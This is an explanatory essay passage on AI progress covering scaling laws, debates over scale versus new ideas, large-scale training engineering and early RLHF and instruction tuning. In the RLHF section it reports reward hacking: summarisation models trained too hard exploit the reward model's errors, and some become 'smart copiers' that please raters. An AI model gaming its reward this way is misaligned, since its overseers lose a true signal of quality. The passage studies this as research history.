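The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added when a model is too small to represent everything in the text, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. With the best choice of N and D for each compute budget, this becomes the formula for compute in the first section.

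They estimated the best division in two other ways. At each of nine compute budgets, they varied the size of the model and looked for the lowest loss. They also used the loss curves from training to find the best model for each amount of compute. Across the three methods, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.46 to 0.50, and the best amount of data as compute to the power of 0.50 to 0.54. Developers who double the size of a model should therefore roughly double its training tokens.

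Suppose a laboratory has GPT-3's budget of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues give the best size as 1.3 billion parameters times the compute in petaflop/s-days to the power 0.73. Their formula uses the minimum compute needed for a given loss, which is half the actual compute at the batch size they recommend. Half of 3,640 is 1,820, and 1,820^0.73 is about 240, so the best model has 312 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the budget then covers 168 billion tokens. Under the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, the same budget should go to a model of about 50 billion parameters and 1.05 trillion tokens. Their formula gives these losses:

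| Division of the budget | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 312 billion | 168 billion | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.04 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 50 billion | 1.05 trillion | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.96 |

In the first row, almost all the avoidable loss comes from too little data, so an even larger model would barely help. GPT-3 was less extreme than a model built by the rule OpenAI had published. The first row also depends on the halving. Gundlach and colleagues apply the Kaplan rule without it, which would give a model of more than 500 billion parameters.

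DeepMind tested its prediction on a real model. It had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and now spent about the same compute training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, against Gopher's 60.0%, and 65.1% against 54.4% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks. It also needed less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. Chinchilla had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different mixture of text, so its higher scores may not be due entirely to the change in model size and training data. But the gain was large, and people who measure algorithmic progress count the correction as an efficiency gain.

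### Why the error took two years to surface

Hoffmann and colleagues blame the training schedule first. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and developers lower it towards the end of a run so that the model settles. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, set for about 130 billion tokens, and read off the loss at earlier points as if the run had ended there. The models had not settled by those points, so short runs looked worse than they would have with schedules of their own. At small budgets, this made a small model with a longer run seem best. The distortion faded at larger budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with budget than it really did.

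*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the discrepancy mainly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and to the small size of their models. They left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a vector, because doing so gave cleaner curves. Based on figures in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this count leaves out 93.5% of the parameters in a model with 5 million but only 8.4% in one with 902 million, so a 174-fold increase in size looks like about 2,500-fold. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million parameters, where the distortion is severe.

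Their formula also has no minimum loss like Hoffmann and colleagues' E, although they knew that the loss could not fall to zero. They noticed that their laws contradicted each other at large scale, because the recommended data grew too slowly to support the loss they predicted. They estimated that the laws would break down at a loss of about 1.7 and around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, only about three times what GPT-3 used. The compute estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

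The mistake wasted little compute at the scale of the original experiments, as Byrnes suggested. The two rules agree at about 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10²¹, the Kaplan rule recommends 4.7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla rule 2.9 billion. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model up to 2.2 times the best size wastes no more than 20% of the compute. At GPT-3's compute budget, the recommendations differ sixfold, and a run was too expensive to repeat with a different split between parameters and training tokens. Other developers copied OpenAI's choice. Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 178 to 530 billion parameters, and all were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

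The corrected law also has problems. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found the uncertainty ranges that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their formula's exponents implausibly narrow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) nonetheless concludes that the practical advice holds up. A newer formula in *Skaling* (2026), which combines the size and data terms more as Kaplan and colleagues did, cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds on one set of runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats all such laws as local fits, because the slope can differ between ranges of sizes.

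### Sutton and Branwen

A year before GPT-3, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit computation have won by a large margin over 70 years of AI research, because the cost of computation keeps falling. He argued that researchers underrate compute and tend to work as if their computers would stay the same, so they build human knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helps for a while and then holds the systems back.

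He gave four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and in Go the winning programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced expert knowledge of words and sounds, and in computer vision, learned features displaced hand-designed ones.

Sutton's prediction was general, with no dates or quantities, and he did not discuss transformers. He also left considerable room for new methods, since search and learning are themselves ideas and he wanted researchers to build in "meta-methods" that can find complicated structure on their own. His essay amounts to advice about which new ideas to pursue, and someone who holds the new-ideas view can accept most of it.

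The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that the successes Sutton cited had also needed a lot of human ingenuity. For example, people designed the convolutional networks that succeeded in computer vision so that an object counts as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton had mentioned convolution as one of the few built-in assumptions that remained. They disagreed mostly about how much credit such an assumption deserves.

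In 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a more specific case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without special design. The weak form, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must still invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, though each part will need a lot of compute.

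Gwern's argument for the strong form begins with predicting text. Knowing how often each letter occurs cuts a model's error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Vocabulary and common word associations bring it below 3, and at around 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains are tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits and the remaining gap between models and humans at more than 0.4. He argues that this gap contains the causal reasoning and common sense that models lack, so a model that closed it would have to have learned them.

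He acknowledges that the argument shows a perfect predictor would be intelligent, but not that any affordable model would get close. Training might need more text than exists, or the architecture's performance might level off first. He had expected scaling to stop producing worthwhile gains before 100 billion parameters. He knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and he couldn't predict them for the next model either.

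Gwern predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be worth training, and that another thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. The loss forecast extends a power law that has no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated a floor of 1.69, so 1.24 was probably too optimistic, although the texts and tokenisers differ. Gwern also seems to be mistaken that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, because he compares a figure in bits with one in natural-logarithm units. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.73. If he is right about GPT-3's new abilities, they came from a smaller drop in loss than he thought.

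He gave architecture less credit than Sutton did, suggesting that recurrent networks would probably have worked too and that the main advantage of transformers is efficiency. But he called GPT-3's design obsolete, expected better designs to make models much more powerful, and imagined future systems that would add images, video and reinforcement learning to text prediction. His position was therefore weaker than the claim that scaling up the same kind of model would be enough.

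A sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that bigger models would be smart only in ways that GPT-3 and even GPT-2 already were. Later models are not a clean test of this prediction, because developers added new kinds of training as they added compute.

### The decision to scale

Other researchers had noticed the regularity before OpenAI. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier power laws for data. The Baidu group had found that data should grow faster than model size, the opposite of OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI's newer contribution was to include compute and use the curves to decide how to spend a budget. A laboratory could now train small models cheaply and use them to estimate the loss of a model that would cost millions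 of dollars.

Groups other than OpenAI were also building larger models, reaching 8 billion, 11 billion and, at Microsoft, 17 billion parameters by early 2020. Many researchers saw signs of diminishing returns, because the last doubling in size had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. GPT-3, ten times as large as Microsoft's model, then added 8 points, even without examples in the prompt.

Gwern thought that Google and DeepMind had the money, chips and people to build GPT-3 and lacked only the belief that it would work. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that deep learning had all the ideas but lacked conviction, as well as data and compute. The reception of GPT-3 fits this account. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled a consensus that the paper was disappointing. In 2020 he had doubted that GPT-3 would set off an arms race, but by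 early 2022 several developers had trained models as large or larger.

The decision to scale can count as a new idea in that, without OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 might have arrived a year or two later. This is a guess based on how long imitators took, and the delay could have been longer because the imitators already knew that the result was worth having. The scaling laws are weaker support for the new-ideas view. They are a discovery about how models improve with more compute, and the law OpenAI followed was wrong about how to divide that compute between model size and training data. DeepMind's correction has a better claim to be a method, because it produced a better model with the same compute.

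## The engineering behind large training runs, 2018 to 2026

Scaling laws predict the loss a given amount of compute will reach, but a developer still has to get that compute from thousands of chips training one model. Meta budgeted about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each H100 GPU delivered about 400 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one GPU would need 3,000 years to train the model, and 16,384 would need a little over two months.

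The first limit on training a large model is memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 GPU has 80. Training also needs a gradient for every parameter (the correction computed from the latest text) and usually two running averages for the optimiser. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.5 terabytes for this model, which fills the memory of 81 H100s before they process any text.

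When developers split a model across many chips, the chips have to exchange partial results and sit idle while the data travels. Rounding errors can also make a run fail, and with so many parts running for weeks, something breaks every few hours.

### Dividing a model among thousands of chips

In *data parallelism*, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different texts. After each step the GPUs add up their gradients, so all copies make the same update. This speeds up training but saves no memory.

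ZeRO, which Microsoft researchers published in 2019, removes the duplication. Each GPU adds up the gradients for its own share of the parameters, updates that share, and sends the new values to the others, so it needs to store the optimiser's running averages only for its share. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which describes ByteDance's training system, explains that this version of ZeRO sends no more data than ordinary data parallelism and is the one in common use. A more thorough version also divides the parameters.

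*Tensor parallelism*, which NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software applied to transformers in 2019, splits individual matrix multiplications across GPUs. If two GPUs each hold half the columns of a matrix, each computes half of the output, and they then swap halves. They have to make this exchange in every layer, so developers usually keep each group of GPUs inside a single server, where the links are fastest.

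*Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU a consecutive set of layers. Google's GPipe used it for large networks in 2018. The second GPU cannot start until the first has finished, so developers cut each batch of text into micro-batches that follow one another through the pipeline. GPUs are still idle while the pipeline fills and empties. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle to useful time as

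(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of stages, M the number of micro-batches, and V the number of separate blocks of layers each GPU holds. With 16 stages, 16 micro-batches and one block per GPU, the idle time is 94% of the useful time. With four blocks per GPU, so that the text goes round the pipeline four times, it falls to 23%, though the GPUs then have to exchange data more often.

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, combined the three kinds of parallelism and ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. Interleaving blocks of layers across the pipeline's GPUs improved speed by more than 10%. Meta used the same combination for Llama 3 and added ZeRO's division of memory. Eight GPUs shared each matrix, 16 such groups formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines worked on different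 texts, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. For the last part of training, on texts of 131,072 tokens, Meta also divided each text among 16 groups and cut the number of pipelines accordingly.

### Fewer bits and faster attention

Developers long used 32 bits to store each number, then 16, and some now use 8. On recent GPUs, each halving roughly doubles the peak speed of arithmetic and halves the memory needed, but it also makes rounding coarser. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 again. Doing so a thousand times still gives 1 instead of 4.

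Training adds up many small gradients, so this kind of error matters. *Mixed precision* avoids most of it by multiplying in a short format and adding in a long one. Meta, for example, accumulated Llama 3's gradients in 32 bits. Its engineers also found several numerical faults by running the same training with the model divided in different ways and comparing the losses, which should have matched.

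DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reduced much of the arithmetic in training its DeepSeek-V3 model to 8 bits, while passing results between components in BF16. Others had already trained smaller models with 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents the run as the first validation of the method on an extremely large model, and reports that no loss spike required a return to an earlier state.

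FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, speeds up attention without changing its result. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head computes a table of 67 million weights. Older software wrote the table to the GPU's main memory and read it back, and the chip spent much of its time waiting for these transfers. FlashAttention computes the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and keeps only the running sum. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a threefold training speed-up in some settings and a smaller one in others. A commenter on the essay thought the factor of three applied only to the attention step.

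### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network in each layer. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces that network in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The idea is older than the transformer, which in 2017 outperformed a translation system that used it.

DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts in a layer. For each token, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each expert, picks the eight with the highest scores, and combines their outputs in proportion to the scores. One further expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

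If most tokens go to the same few experts, the chips holding the other experts sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a bias to each expert's score, lowering it after any step in which the expert received too many tokens and raising it after a step with too few. The bias affects only the choice of experts. Suppose a token can go to two experts and scores 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 with A, B and C. It would normally go to A and B. If A is overloaded and its bias has dropped to −0.15, the token goes to B and C, and their outputs are still weighted by the original scores, in the ratio 0.55 to 0.50.

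In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to cross the network and back in every layer that uses them. This was a serious obstacle for DeepSeek, which trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Its engineers wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe that feeds in micro-batches from both ends, so a GPU can compute on one while sending data for another. They also saved enough memory to do without tensor parallelism, which needs fast links. DualPipe keeps two copies of the parameters, and according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), later work showed that the two-way flow was unnecessary.

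Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, estimate that training this mixture-of-experts model took about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3 model, which is dense. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Llama 3's total. The researchers, who work at DeepSeek, write that mixture-of-experts models match or beat dense ones with much less computation. But the two models also differ in data and many training details, so the experts may explain only part of the reduction. DeepSeek estimates that the run cost $5.6 million at $2 per GPU hour, excluding earlier research and test runs.

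### How much of a chip's speed developers get

*Model FLOPs utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the operations the model requires. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows Google's paper on its PaLM model in counting the operations per token as

6N + 12LHQT

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads, Q the size of each head and T the length of the text. ByteDance's MegaScale system trained a model with 175 billion parameters at 1.98 million tokens a second. The formula gives 1.08 trillion operations per token, so the model needed 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The 12,288 A100 GPUs had a combined peak of 3.8 × 10¹⁸, which makes a utilisation of 56%. Jiang and colleagues report 55.2%.

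| Run or test | Chips | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2021 | 3,072 A100 | 52% |
| PaLM, 2022 | About 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Megatron-LM, as ByteDance ran it, 2024 | 12,288 A100 | 41.2% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,288 A100 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | About 39% (calculated) |
| Llama 4, 2025 | About 32,000 H100 | 39% |
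| Beam, 2026 | B300 | 21% |

The PaLM and Llama 4 figures come from a comment on Byrnes's essay, and the commenter says an AI model drafted most of the comment. The DeepSeek figure follows from its 250 billion operations per token and 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, assuming that an H800 has the same BF16 peak as an H100. Measured against the chip's 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, the figure would be about 20%.

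Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, has not risen since 2021, and the latest figure is by far the lowest. But peak speeds have risen, so a lower share can still mean more computation per chip. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% of a B300's peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second, or about 470 trillion per chip, which is more than Meta got from an H100 at 41%. High utilisation is also harder to reach on larger clusters. When ByteDance went from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs on the same problem, utilisation fell from 48.7% to 41.2% with Megatron-LM and from 59.1% to 55.2% with MegaScale.

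### When the hardware fails

Most large runs are synchronous, so all chips finish a step before any starts the next. If a chip fails, the whole job stops, and every chip reloads the last saved copy of the model. The table converts published counts into a rate per chip. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives the counts for BLOOM and OPT, two models from 2022, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives those for Meta's later jobs.

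| Run | GPUs | Interruptions reported | Per 1,000 GPUs per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 3–5 |
| OPT | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | Over 20 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | 3.7 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.0 |
| Meta estimate | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 5.6 |

At Meta, the interruption rate per chip seems to have fallen about tenfold between OPT and the 32,000-GPU job, though the counts follow different rules. Of the 466 interruptions to Llama 3, 47 were planned, and Meta traced about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to make a significant intervention only three times. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system reached 97%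 over three months on 9,600 GPUs, despite more than 38,000 outright failures.

Salpekar and colleagues estimated that at 100,000 GPUs, a restart would take 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, leaving 44% of the time for training. They proposed splitting the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. The returning group copies the current model from the other groups and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, which would raise useful training time to 80%. They tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated to larger clusters.

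The size of this gain depends on the cluster failing every 18 minutes. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU cluster with eight GPUs per server would fail about every 50 minutes, and the old method would already keep it training 80% of the time.

A defective chip can return wrong numbers without stopping the job or producing an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Numerical faults interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and engineers traced the interruptions to seven machines after investigations that lasted from hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

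Slow machines are another hidden problem, since a synchronous job runs at the speed of the slowest machine. ByteDance found that about 0.5% of its machines were slowing the rest. Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat slowed the chips.

### Reinforcement learning on large clusters

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material during the run, whereas pre-training text is ready before the run begins. Many chips generate answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer updates the parameters. Generation proceeds one token at a time and depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed.

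The answers also differ in length, so a synchronous system waits for the longest. An asynchronous system trains on the answers that have arrived while the rest are still being generated, so some of the answers it trains on come from a slightly older version of the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes asynchronous post-training, in which the speed of the run also depends on how fast finished answers reach the trainer.

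Longer chains of thought make generation speed more important. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated that the network links between servers limit a model like DeepSeek-V3 to a theoretical maximum of about 67 tokens a second for one answer. At that speed, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes two and a half minutes. With 72 GPUs joined by links 18 times as fast, the theoretical maximum would be about 1,200 tokens a second, and the same chain would take 8 seconds. DeepSeek also compresses the keys and values the model stores for each earlier token to 70 kilobytes, compared with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3, which leaves more memory for longer answers.

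For Llama 3's post-training, Meta generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt and kept the best, and better handling of memory more than doubled the speed of that step. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 of its 2.8 million GPU hours, so the efficiency of post-training hardly affected the budget. That efficiency matters more when developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning, as they began to do after DeepSeek-R1.

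### Barnett's catalogue

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used by the experiments in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips. He wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow the discovery of better methods.

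By his categories, nine of the 36 are techniques for training on many chips, and seven reduce the resources each step needs, for example by using fewer bits or less memory. These 16 outnumber the changes to the architecture two to one. Thirteen of the 16 produce mathematically the same result as the method they replaced.

Such methods take few operations to develop, because researchers can confirm that the answer is unchanged without training a model to the end. Barnett rated the compute used to develop nine innovations as negligible, and eight of these were systems work. These methods do need large clusters, however. The work that combined the three kinds of parallelism in Megatron-LM used more than 5,000 times the chip capacity that went into the transformer.

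Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or with no more than eight H100s. But seven of the nine techniques for training on many chips used at least twice the capacity of eight H100s. Among innovations whose compute could be measured, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. He counted only published experiments, so failed attempts are missing, and he included no closed models. He also did not measure how much each innovation was worth.

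### Many small gains

ByteDance did measure the worth of its changes to MegaScale, by adding them one after another to Megatron-LM on 256 GPUs:

| Change | Utilisation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Megatron-LM baseline | 47.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward network computed side by side | 52.3% |
| Attention limited to a sliding window | 53.3% |
| Communication overlapped with computation, in three steps | 59.5% |
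| Faster basic operations | 61.2% |
| Data loading and other fixes | 62.3% |
| Larger batches with a different optimiser | 65.3% |

The largest single change made training 1.10 times as fast, and all the changes together made it 1.37 times as fast. Two of the changes alter the model, and ByteDance checked on a 13-billion-parameter model that the loss stayed about the same.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly wrote in 2025 that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2 times and less often find larger ones. He included changes that only make a model run more efficiently on the same hardware. He guessed that the gains now total about a factor of four a year, compared with the 1.68 his team estimated in 2020. Reaching a factor of four takes about eight improvements of 1.2 times, or two of 2 times.

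### Is the work under-credited?

Measures of progress based on FLOP don't capture most of this. If two systems perform the same operations and one finishes in half the time, their training compute is equal, so the faster one has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1. All 13 of Barnett's mathematically equivalent innovations therefore have a gain of 1. They would count as progress if it were measured in GPU hours or dollars. By that standard, MegaScale's advantage over Megatron-LM on 12,288 GPUs is equivalent to having 1.34 times as many chips.

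Byrnes accepts that the work is laborious and matters for cost, but argues that it has a ceiling, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and numbers can't have fewer than one bit. He guesses that these optimisations might make a careless first implementation 20 times more efficient, and perhaps yield a factor of 3 once some of the easy gains are gone. They can't keep yielding tenfold gains every two years. The published figures support him, since a laboratory running at 40% of peak could improve by at most 2.5 times, and the share of peak achieved has shown no upward trend.

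He also warns that people can easily count the gains twice. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 60% of peak, for a total of 6 × 10¹⁸. It buys 20,000 more. Communication problems in the larger cluster reduce utilisation to 40%, and the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁹. After some months the engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, and the total rises to 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

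The laboratory now has three times the compute it began with. This is equivalent to tripling the chips at unchanged utilisation, or to a factor of 2 from the purchase multiplied by 1.5 from the engineering. The threefold growth in FLOP measured from the finished run already includes the engineers' 1.5. An analyst who multiplies by 1.5 again as "algorithmic progress" counts it twice and gets 4.5, although the chips perform only three times as many operations.

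Byrnes suspects that Amodei's fourfold yearly figure includes gains of this kind, though he acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about training than he does. Amodei's wording allows that reading, since he wrote that new hardware also shifts the curve and that the older figure of 1.68 left out efficiency and hardware. If the newer figure includes them, forecasters shouldn't multiply it by the growth in compute.

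The ceiling limits how fast these gains can grow, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened without them. A laboratory confined to one server with eight H100s would need almost 400 years to perform the computation used to train Llama 3. Like the transformer, parallel training let laboratories use compute that they could not have used otherwise, however much money they had. The pure-scaling view is therefore more accurate for the network, which changed little after 2018, than for the software that trains it.

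Losing any one of GPipe, Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism or ZeRO would probably have delayed the field by only months, because three companies were finding different ways around the same shortage of memory. By Barnett's dates, GPipe appeared in November 2018, Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism in September 2019 and ZeRO 17 days later. Few others could have worked on the problem, because it arises only on large clusters and solutions can be tested only there.

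## Instruction tuning and RLHF, 2017 to 2023

Scale and better engineering lower a model's loss, but a model that predicts text well does not necessarily do what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story requests, a reasonable guess at how a web page of writing prompts would continue. Developers changed this behaviour with instruction tuning and RLHF.

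### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a high score, called the reward, but many goals have no obvious scoring formula. A person can recognise a good backflip but would struggle to define one mathematically. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and had them pick the better clip. A separate neural network, the *reward model*, learned to score each clip so that the difference between two scores predicted which clip the person would choose. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

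The system then trained to maximise the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, and people judged less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues credited the basic approach to earlier researchers and said their contribution was scaling it up to deep networks and harder tasks.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons instead improved the results very little.

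Summarisation went less well. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Some raters may have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, which would have taught the models to copy.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised the raters much more closely and used larger models. They measured how often raters preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one written by the person who posted it. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on raters' comparisons won 61% of the time, while a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43%. The comparison-trained models wrote longer summaries,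 which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

In the same experiments, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model towards higher and higher predicted reward. Raters liked its summaries more at first, then less, until a high predicted reward was a sign of a bad summary. This happens because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and with enough training the summarisation model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

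### Instruction tuning

Other groups got models to follow instructions without human comparisons of model outputs. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and question answering and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They trained a 137-billion-parameter Google model on the result and called it FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and tested the model on a type left out of training.

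FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no examples in the prompt. Models trained on the same tasks without instructions did substantially worse. FLAN gained little on tasks that were already written as an unfinished sentence, where an instruction adds nothing. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model trained in much the same way on templates from 36 contributors. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not trained on. T0 is about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, but its base model had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens against GPT-3's 300 billion, so it could have used up to a quarter of GPT-3's compute. T0's results also show that the size below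 which instruction tuning does harm is not fixed, because the method worked at 11 billion parameters with a different base model and more varied prompts.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, for which OpenAI combined demonstrations with comparisons. OpenAI started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

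In the first stage, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts as demonstrations, and the model learned to predict those answers just as it had learned to predict web text.

In the second stage the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from every pair in a ranking. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, its loss is

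loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that a rater prefers the first, and the loss is 0.20. If the model had the two scores the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.70, and training would push the scores apart in the right direction.

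In the third stage the model answers 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model to score higher. To keep the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of the first stage:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

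Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, π_start(y|x) is the probability the first-stage model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example with β = 0.5, the reward model scores one answer 3.0 and another 2.2. Training has made the first answer eight times as likely as it was and left the second answer's probability unchanged. The penalty on the first is 0.5 × log 8, or 1.04, which lowers its score to 1.96, while the second stays at 2.2. Making the first answer even more likely would therefore gain nothing. Averaged over answers, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

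This training made the model worse at some older tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced these declines by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the third stage, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests.

### What raters preferred

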